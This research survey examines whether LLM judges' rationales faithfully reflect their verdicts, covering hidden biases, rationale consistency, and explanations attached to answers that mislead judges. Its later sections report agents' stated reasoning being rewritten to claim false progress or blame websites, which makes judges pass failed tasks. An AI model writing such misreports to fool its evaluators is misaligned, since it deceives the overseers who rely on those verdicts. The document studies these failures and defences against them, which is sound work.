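*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoided both weaknesses of the cue-swap measures by counting flips in each direction separately and checking the reasoning only where the decision had flipped. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, on decisions about job, loan and university applications. This task has the same form as grading another model's text, in that the model reads a record, reasons about it and returns a verdict. For each application, a language model wrote two versions that differed in a single attribute, and the tested model decided on both. The paper called an attribute an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

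In one example, a single sentence about a loan applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even though the finances were identical. When it rejected the application, its explanation was that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem. When it approved the application, its explanation was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. Every fact in such an explanation can be correct, so a reader who sees only one version would find nothing wrong with it.

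The hidden effects in this study were mostly small, about 3 to 5 points in hiring. The models also cited many of the attributes in their reasoning. Of the model-attribute pairs that Arcuschin and colleagues did not flag as hidden biases, 83% were excluded because the reasoning cited the attribute too often.

### Reasoning written before the verdict

A model that reasons at length before its verdict has more chance to mention what is influencing it. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling judges what their verdicts would lead to. Three open models labelled answers safe or unsafe. In some runs, the instructions said that low-scoring models would be retrained or permanently shut down, or that high-scoring ones would be released to millions of users. One judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, produces readable reasoning. When told about the millions of users, it labelled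 23.3% of the subtly harmful answers to one set of requests "unsafe", down from 33.1%. A keyword search of its reasoning, covering 4,560 judgments by Gupta and colleagues' count, found no mention of consequences.

Both halves of this result are weaker than they look. On a second set of requests, the same announcement slightly raised the share of "unsafe" labels, from 34.9% to 37.2%. DeepSeek-R1-32B also ran with random sampling, so some of its verdicts would have changed anyway. The count of exactly zero is odd too, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful material. The search may have missed some of the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment on loan decisions is better evidence that reasoning written before a verdict can leave out what influenced that verdict.

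### Cue invariance

Proving that a rationale is faithful would require knowing everything that went into the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a requirement that is easier to test, which they call *cue invariance*. Let X be the texts, C the cue, r the judge's ranking and e its explanation. The judge is cue-invariant if

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

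The first line means that changing the cue does not change the probability of any verdict. In the second line, the average of φ must also stay the same, where φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording fits the label.

Tapwal and colleagues call this necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge that always chose the first answer and always praised its clarity would pass for every label, because its choice and stated reason would never change. Cue invariance also rules out some judges whose rationales are faithful. A judge that favoured newer answers and gave that as its reason would fail the first line.

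To test for invariance, Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare two summaries of a document under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels naming the source of each summary, an LLM or older summarising software |
| Flip | The same labels, exchanged |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | Flipped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise |

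In most of the experiments, one LLM had in fact written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, which removes differences in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs; one found no clear winner in 94 and the other in 92, so the right verdict was usually a tie.

The five judges were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, none of them ever declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1 in 54% of cases without labels, 100% with true labels, 80% with flipped labels and 96% with placebo badges. These judges are not cue-invariant. But Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B chose summary 1 every time with both true and flipped labels, whereas a judge that simply preferred the LLM label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were flipped. Something about the presence of labels, mostly not their meaning, changed the verdicts.

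Tapwal and colleagues also measured how far a rationale changes when the verdict does not. They took the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict with no labels and with flipped ones, and turned each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two rationales is

δ = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 for identical rationales and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The reported averages were 0.75 to 0.81, which Tapwal and colleagues read as substantial rewriting. By their own formula, though, a distance of 0.78 means a cosine of −0.56, which would make the two rationales close to opposites. That is hard to believe of two short comments on the same summaries, so the figure probably comes from a different calculation. In a separate test, in which they padded one summary with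 redundant text, the distances under the ordinary prompt were a more plausible 0.14 to 0.18.

A legal experiment gives a plainer example of stated reasons changing while the verdict stays the same. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a simulated war crimes case, and in one version they told it to apply a particular legal philosophy. GPT-4o upheld the conviction under every philosophy they tried, but its reasons changed. As a formalist, who applies the law as written, it cited the law. As a realist, who also weighs a ruling's practical and moral effects, it wrote about the realities of modern conflict and the need to hold people accountable.

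### Fixing the evidence first

Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, *Proof-Before-Preference*, makes the judge collect its evidence before it states any preference. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and backs every note with a passage from the document or the summaries. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it must use only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The totals decide the verdict, and the final explanation may refer only to the recorded evidence.

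They compared this with the ordinary prompt and with a prompt that only lists the four criteria. The table shows how often the five judges declared a tie.

| Prompt | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Criteria listed | 71–84% | 8–22% | 7–21% | 10–24% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 82–94% | 83–93% | 82–92% | 82–93% |

Listing the criteria helped only when there were no labels, and most of the ties disappeared once labels were added. When the evidence was fixed first, the labels made almost no difference. When judges gave verdicts with the labels flipped and then learned the true labels, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the ordinary prompt and 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference.

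These results are less impressive than they look, because the pairs were nearly equal and a judge that always answered "tie" would have done even better. The experiment therefore can't show whether the method still finds the better summary when there is one, and the method hasn't been tested on strong judges. The judge also sees the labels while it writes its notes, so a label could still influence which passages it quotes. A person can at least check the quoted passages.

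If the judge doesn't need a label, leaving it out is simpler and takes less work than any of this. That won't work for cues inside the candidate, such as its style or an accompanying explanation.

### Do human graders give better reasons?

One reply is that people don't report what influenced their decisions either. Posner and Saran's case came from an earlier experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide the same appeal. Some judges read about a defendant who regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, while others read about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character had no obvious bearing on the legal question, which was whether helping an army that committed war crimes is itself a crime when the help was not specifically directed at those crimes.

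Posner and Saran estimate that the human judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction about 35 percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They wrote about precedent and the statute, much as an LLM judge writes about clarity and completeness.

This evidence is weaker than that from the cue-swap experiments. Each judge decided only one version of the case, so the effect is visible across the group but can't be traced to any single ruling. Posner and Saran add that remorse might have some legal relevance, because a judge could take it as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent. Still, sympathy seems to have influenced at least some of the judges.

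GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times. Its rulings followed precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference, so its reasons were probably faithful in leaving out sympathy. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but its reasons still didn't mention it. By the paper's wording, GPT-4o endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often, which is the opposite of what the human judges did. Newer models varied. For instance, Llama 4 Scout's rulings showed a sympathy effect, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not.

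Labels also influence people, though perhaps less than they influence models. In Haverals and Martin's study, 556 people chose between the same passages as the models. Swapping the labels shifted the people's choices by 14 percentage points and the models' by 34.

The reply is therefore a fair comparison, but it doesn't make a rationale better evidence. If human and LLM judges both leave out what moved them, neither's reasons can show that a verdict was free of irrelevant influence. The omission can also matter more with an LLM, because a single model may grade many thousands of answers and apply the same unmentioned preference to all of them, whereas the preferences of 31 people will partly cancel out.

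An LLM judge's verdicts are easier to test than a person's. A person remembers a case they have decided, so it is hard to get a fresh ruling from them with one detail changed. An LLM judge has no memory of its first verdict in a new call, so anyone who suspects that a label affected a grade can swap the labels and have it judge the same pair again.

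## Can a reader tell from the explanation whether the verdict is sound?

A convincing explanation is evidence for a verdict only if the judge writes convincing explanations less often when it is wrong than when it is right. In an invented example, a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right, and a reader finds its explanation convincing for 72 of the 80 right verdicts and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 88 verdicts with convincing explanations, 72 are right. That is 82%, barely above the 80% the reader could have assumed without reading the explanations. The 12 unconvincing explanations are more informative, since only 8 of those verdicts, or 67%, are right. If the explanations had been convincing for only 4 of the wrong verdicts, a convincing one would have meant a 95% chance that the verdict was right.

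Researchers have seldom measured the gap between those two rates. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at studies that credit written explanations with making judges more transparent. None of the studies tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some never evaluated them at all, and others checked only whether they were coherent or stable.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of expert human graders. (They are a different group from Wang, Zhang and Choi, who studied score distributions.) Their measure, *Rationale Consistency*, is the average share of the experts' reasons that a judge also gives. They computed it in four steps:

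1. They took 1,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts chose the better answer and wrote down why.
2. GPT-5 broke the experts' comments into separate, concrete points and dropped the vague ones, leaving three to seven points per pair.
3. The judge listed five reasons, the most important first, and then gave its verdict.
4. Another language model matched each expert point with at most one of the judge's reasons. It scored each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully made).

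For each pair, the match scores add up to a total, and

Rationale Consistency = average of (total match score / number of expert points)

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from earning credit several times over with one broad reason.

In one example, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B and made four points: A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and goes over 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose B. The explanation from o3 covered every point except the hashtags, so it scored 3/4. The explanation from o3-mini mentioned B's heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", its emoji and its clearer option labels. None of these matched the experts' points, so it scored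 0/4.

A reader can check o3's point about length by counting, and two of A's ads do run to about 120 characters with their hashtags. By contrast, o3-mini gave B credit for stating the limit in a heading rather than for keeping to it. B did keep to it, so the verdict was right, but a response could include the same heading and still exceed the limit.

Across 19 models, accuracy ranged only from roughly 76% to 82%, while consistency varied much more. The accuracy of o3-mini was close to o3's, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. Wang and colleagues report a consistency of 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.359 for GPT-5, and the best models reached only about 0.4.

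A low score doesn't prove that a judge reasoned badly. The instructions told GPT-5 to keep only the faults that experts had found, so a judge that explains its choice by naming the winner's strengths gets little credit. A judge may also notice a real fault that the experts missed. A high score doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful either, because a judge could list all the experts' reasons and still have chosen the answer for its label. The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that phrase means a model pretending to share its developers' goals, and nothing in these results suggests that the judges were pretending.

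### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

Developers usually train judges by rewarding correct verdicts, whatever the reasons. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a judge that way and another with a combined reward:

reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a judge earns nothing for good reasons if its verdict is wrong. The rationale reward is higher when the experts' points come early in the judge's list. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge's list contains two of them. If those two points are first and second in the list, the rationale reward is (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5. If they are fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 ≈ 0.16.

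| | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts only | Rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

During training, both versions of the judge improved about equally at choosing the right answer, but one version's explanations got worse. They increasingly consisted of vague remarks, such as that the code has a logical error, without showing where. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this decline.

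The higher consistency on HelpSteer3 is expected because the training rewarded it, and on creative writing the judge finished only slightly above its starting point. Accuracy on other benchmarks is better evidence that the reasons helped. Compared with training on verdicts alone, the combined reward raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter model. On RM-Bench, which tests judges on subtle differences between answers, the gains were 2 to 3 points.

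Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge began to give verdicts that conflicted with its reasons. Such conflicts occurred in 16.5% of cases when they added the two rewards together, compared with 0.9% when they multiplied them.

### When the rubric scores don't add up to the verdict

A filled-in rubric is also an explanation, since the ratings seem to show why the judge preferred one answer. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how well such ratings account for the verdict. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. In a single reply, the judge rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. A program converted the five ratings and the verdict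 to a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers then looked for the weights that best reproduce a judge's overall verdicts from its own criterion scores:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

R² is the share of the variation in the verdicts that this equation accounts for. It would be 1 for a judge whose verdict was always the average of its five scores, and near 0 for a judge whose verdicts were unrelated to its scores. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a more flexible equation that lets criteria interact, and called the higher of the two R² values *schematic adherence*. The remainder is the share of the variation that the rubric doesn't explain.

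| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for each subject, so correctness might rightly weigh more in a question about code than in one about a poem. With a single equation for all questions, such changes count as unexplained. The program also recorded "no preference" whenever it could not extract a rating from a reply, which adds noise. Changing weights can hardly explain why DeepSeek-R1-32B did so much worse than GPT-4o mini with the same instructions, although failed replies might explain part of the gap. All four judges are old by late-2026 standards.

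High adherence doesn't prove careful grading either. A judge that formed a general impression and then filled in the rubric to match would have adherence close to 100%. Something like this seems to happen. In one of the two sets of models that Feuer and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93, even though completeness and conciseness ought to conflict at least some of the time. A reader may count five good marks as five separate points in an answer's favour when they carry little more information than one.

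Arena-Hard Auto turns its verdicts into a ranking with Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. The criterion scores accounted for at least 99.8% of the variation in that ranking, so the leaderboard showed no sign of trouble. Feuer and colleagues think the conversion hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. Random errors may instead cancel out over hundreds of questions, leaving the ranking sound. A sound ranking would still not help someone reading the rubric for one answer, because single verdicts would remain erratic.

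### Finding the step that mattered

In a long rationale, a reader naturally looks for the point at which the judge made up its mind. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether such points are visible in the text. They studied solutions to mathematics problems, not judges' rationales. They cut each solution off after every step, had the same model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The importance of a step is then

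share of continuations reaching that answer after the step − share before it

One solution to a geometry problem contains two steps that look alike. The model first suspects an error in how it set up the problem and decides to check, but this changes nothing. It then suspects an error in the coordinates of point A, which leads it to find a wrong sign and raises the share from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like the second are rare. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only 1.8% of the steps changed the share by a clear margin, which the researchers set at 10 percentage points. They asked other language models to rate each step's importance from the text alone, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training the raters helped, but mostly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that trained raters considered most important, 55%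 to 60% of those in wrong solutions had mattered, compared with 8% to 16% of those in correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest this may be partly because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than the step that led to the right answer.

The importance measure can show when written reasoning made no difference. It can't show whether an argument is complete, because a logically necessary step has an importance of zero if the model would have worked it out anyway. Du and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. With the cue, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but only 15% of responses contained at least one step that mattered, compared with 58% without it. Anyone who can rerun a judge could apply the same method to a rationale that comes before the verdict, to see at what point the verdict settled.

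Asking another LLM to check the explanation is cheaper, but the result depends heavily on how the question is worded. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three LLM judges rated explanations that 20 models had written for denied requests. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.) They were only slightly better at identifying explanations whose advice would work, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62. When the question was instead whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, one of the judges reached 0.97 at identifying advice that would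 work.

### Do people accept more wrong verdicts when an explanation comes with them?

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to an LLM judge's rationale. The closest comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports a set of experiments at Google DeepMind. The AI in these experiments does the job of a judge. It reads a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini, searches the web and labels the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Human raters recruited online did the same task, and different groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

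When the AI had labelled a sentence correctly, raters working alone were right 71.3% of the time, while those who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning were right 86% of the time. When the AI had labelled a sentence wrongly, raters who saw the same display were significantly less accurate than those working alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the display did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Jain and colleagues had warned the raters that the AI's rating could be wrong.

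When the AI was wrong about a sentence, raters who saw only its verdict were slightly less accurate than unaided raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the harm came from the material shown with the verdict, though the paper reports no direct test of the verdict alone against the verdict with reasoning on those sentences. A fluent explanation wasn't necessary to mislead raters, since a verdict with just a confidence percentage also misled them.

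The display that worked best showed only search results and word-for-word quotations from web pages, without a verdict or reasoning. Raters who used it were right 79.3% of the time where the AI was right, and 64.0% where it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

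Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied predictions instead of grades, but varied the explanation more systematically. They had 320 people judge either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they relied more on both right and wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, so a neutral tone does not protect readers from relying too much on an explained prediction.

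*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar finding from an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The strongest evidence that explanations help readers judge an answer comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People saw an AI's answer with or without an explanation written by an LLM. With the explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, up from 62.5%. When the AI was wrong, they still answered correctly 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations by human experts helped much less.

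The most likely reason for the difference is that readers can check some explanations but not others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, so a reader can find a bad step, but a list of facts about a student isn't enough to tell whether the student passed. If this is right, a judge's rationale should help most when it concerns something in the candidate answer, such as a word limit or a sum, and least when it depends on taste or on facts the reader can't look up. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

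Showing the case for the opposite verdict may also help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people evaluated a model they knew was usually right. In one, arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but none of the methods tested had an overall advantage. Jain and colleagues similarly found that raters who saw arguments for both labels were not misled when the AI was wrong but got no benefit when it was right.

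### Errors that a bare score would hide

A reader can check a rationale's claims about a candidate whether or not those claims influenced the verdict. In the book problem from the MT-Bench paper, a reader could have caught GPT-4's wrong total by adding up the subtotals in its rationale, which a verdict alone would not have included.

Rationales can also expose an invented fact that a judge has accepted. In one conversation that Wang and colleagues examined, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Answer A suggested that the user was thinking of Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers, who may have said he was "mesmerized" by her, and explained the metaphor. Answer B replied that no sources supported the story. The experts preferred B because they found no evidence that Howe had ever said this. DeepSeek-R1 chose A, partly because A explained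 the metaphor. A reader can see from this reason that the judge counted an unsupported remark as a strength, and knows what to look up. GPT-5 chose B and listed the same remark as a fault.

An error in the rationale doesn't prove the verdict is wrong. For example, o3-mini picked the better ads for poor reasons. But such an error is a good reason to have someone else grade the answer.

A pattern of errors may be the fault of the rubric rather than the judge. Suppose a rubric gives a mark for "mentions the cause", and a judge awards it to answers that mention the wrong cause. The scores alone would just look too high, but the judge's reasoning would show how it had read the phrase. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system that compares the judge's grades with an expert's and uses the judge's reasoning on the answers where they differ to revise the rubric.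 The expert's grades identify the errors, while the reasoning only suggests a cause and may be wrong. The way to test a revised rubric is to grade the same answers again and see whether the disagreements disappear.

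## Can an explanation attached to an answer mislead the judge?

Answers often come with an explanation, such as a chatbot's justification or the reasoning an AI agent records for each click while booking a hotel. A judge that reads this *candidate explanation* faces much the same problem as a person who reads a judge's rationale, because a model can argue fluently that an answer is right even when it is wrong. Such explanations often make judges more lenient, even when nobody wrote them to deceive.

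### The same answers with different explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and an answer, and rated the answer with one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted either "incorrect" label as a rejection. The images were medical pictures, charts and scenes where models tend to report things that aren't there. The judges had no reference answer, so they had to check the answer against the image.

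GPT-5.4 mini had answered 180 of these questions, 84 correctly and 96 wrongly. Only the text attached to each answer changed. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the plain justification after answering and the step-by-step reasoning while answering. For the persuasive version, it rewrote that reasoning with 41 techniques, including flattery, appeals to authority and threats. These explanations were all 80 to 100 words long.

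Two controls tested whether any text would have the same effect. One used generic filler about examining the image carefully, and the other used reasoning from a different question of the same type. The table gives averages for 14 judges.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
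| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Borrowed reasoning | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when an explanation was attached. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification, 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion, so on average the persuasive techniques added nothing to the effect of a plain justification. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each technique produced, and those ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. Threats lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and a technique that mainly packs in information lowered it by 14.4.

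Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it in 36% to 39% of cases once a plausible explanation was added. They accepted it in 10% of cases when generic filler was added instead, which gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

The controls show that the judges responded to what the explanation said about the particular answer. Filler made them slightly stricter. (Some judges give credit to answers that contain only filler, but that is a separate weakness.) Borrowed reasoning made them so much stricter that they rejected more than half of the right answers, although the answers and images had not changed.

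### Decision criterion and discriminability

Judges accepted more answers, both wrong and right, when the answers came with a plausible explanation. The judges might have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they might have lowered their standard for accepting any answer. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes between these possibilities.

The theory supposes that each answer gives the judge an impression of merit. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold. *Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. The *decision criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With both groups following bell curves of the same width, the two rejection rates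 are enough to calculate them:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z turns a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve is below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 16% is more than one standard deviation below the middle, so z(0.16) is about −1. A lower c means a more lenient judge.

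These are the average rates with no explanation and with a plain justification:

| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| z for wrong answers rejected | z(0.424) = −0.192 | z(0.297) = −0.533 |
| z for right answers rejected | z(0.233) = −0.729 | z(0.126) = −1.146 |
| Discriminability d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The criterion drops by about 0.38, while discriminability hardly changes. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge separately and then averaged them, the criterion fell by 0.39 and discriminability rose by 0.04. The uncertainty range for the change in discriminability is −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction is still possible. The drop in the criterion is well established, and 12 of the 14 judges showed it.

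### Why accuracy hides the change

Without explanations, the judges rejected about 41 of the 96 wrong answers and accepted about 64 of the 84 right ones, so 105 of their 180 verdicts (58%) were correct. With plain justifications, they rejected about 29 wrong answers and accepted about 73 right ones, for 102 correct verdicts (57%). The 9 additional right answers they accepted offset most of the 12 additional wrong answers they missed. Accuracy fell by less than two points with every kind of plausible explanation. For one judge, Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose although its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points.

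The effect on accuracy depends on how many of the answers are right. At the same average rates, explanations would raise accuracy from about 73% to 82% if 90% of the answers were right, but lower it from about 46% to 35% if 90% were wrong. A developer who tests a judge on mostly good answers could conclude that explanations help it, even though they also make it accept more of the bad ones.

### Judges that resisted

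When an explanation was attached, the share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 percentage points on average for the eight open models in the study, and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two commercial models rejected more wrong answers. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rejected 61.5% without an explanation and 63.5% to 67.7% with one. It rejected 69.8% with generic filler, so it seems that any added text made it a little more cautious and that the content mattered little.

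GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers shown alone and 34.4% to 39.3% of those shown with a plausible explanation. Its discriminability rose, but generic filler with no information about the answer raised it too, so the gain is hard to credit to the explanations. On a separate set of questions about everyday photographs, a plain justification lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%.

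All the judges ran at their lowest available reasoning level. That level was higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the other Gemini models, which may have helped it. But more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. When six of the open models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, explanations attached to wrong answers still raised the ratings of those answers by 8 to 14% of the scale, compared with about 14% when the models answered directly.

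The questions were also hard, and the judges averaged only 52% when they answered them directly. A judge that can't answer a question has some reason to rely on an argument, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges got 93% of these right when they answered them directly. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when no explanation was attached and 77% when a persuasive one was. Persuasive explanations still misled the judges on questions they could usually answer, but about half as much as on the hard ones.

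### Rewritten agent reasoning

Judges of AI agents usually receive a record of what the agent did, with screenshots, actions and the reasoning that the agent stated at each step. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much that stated reasoning affects the judge's verdict. The researchers took 800 records of agents carrying out web tasks such as shopping and booking, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the stated reasoning while leaving every screenshot and action unchanged. Because the agents had done the same things, the verdicts of success or failure should not have changed.

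Some rewrites changed only the style, making the reasoning sound more confident or more careful without adding claims. Others changed the content by adding false reports of progress, blaming the website for difficulties or quietly redefining the task. In one record, the user wanted a hotel package from March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, marked the task as a failure when it was given the original reasoning. It marked the task as a success when the reasoning was rewritten to state that the agent had selected March 30, even though the record still showed the click on March 31.

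The main measure was the false-positive rate, here the share of failed tasks that the judge marked as successes. The study's abstract reports a rise of up to 90%, which is a relative increase, not a rise of 90 percentage points. The table shows how much relative and percentage-point increases can differ.

| Judge and rewrite | Original rate | Rate after rewriting | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
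|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented progress | 29.2% | 56.5% | 27.3 points | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, blaming the website | 15.6% | 23.4% | 7.8 points | 50% |
| o4-mini, blaming the website | 6.4% | 13.9% | 7.5 points | 117% |

By the relative measure, o4-mini appears the most easily misled of the three. But even with the rewritten reasoning, it marked fewer failed tasks as successful than GPT-4o did with the original reasoning.

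Invented progress had the largest effect across the nine judges. Confident wording raised the false-positive rate by about 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding wording had little effect. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that rhetoric adds almost nothing to the effect of a plain justification. In both studies, specific statements that would be good evidence if true swayed judges the most.

Misreading the screenshots explains only part of this. Invented claims of progress still raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 17.5 percentage points when it received written descriptions instead of the screenshots.

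*Gaming the Judge* also includes a small test with live agents, one of which was told to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Two judges overestimated its success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points. Some of that gap is probably ordinary leniency, since GPT-4o passed 29% of failed tasks in the main experiment even with the original reasoning.

In the main experiment, another model was instructed to write the misleading text. The results therefore show how such reasoning can affect a judge, but not how often agents write it unprompted or learn to write it when they are trained on a judge's verdicts.

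### Warnings and rubrics

Warning the judge reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Gaming the Judge* tested a warning that told judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. When the agent's thoughts claimed invented progress, the warning reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 27 points to 18, and the rise for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 from 7.5 to 3. For Pixtral 12B, a small open model, the rise fell only from 36 points to 32.

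A rubric helped some judges too, but less consistently. The judge first listed the key points the task required, then checked the record against them. Taking a majority vote over many verdicts also helped a little. GPT-4o's relative rise fell from nearly 93% with 4 votes to about 84% with 32, which took eight times the computation.

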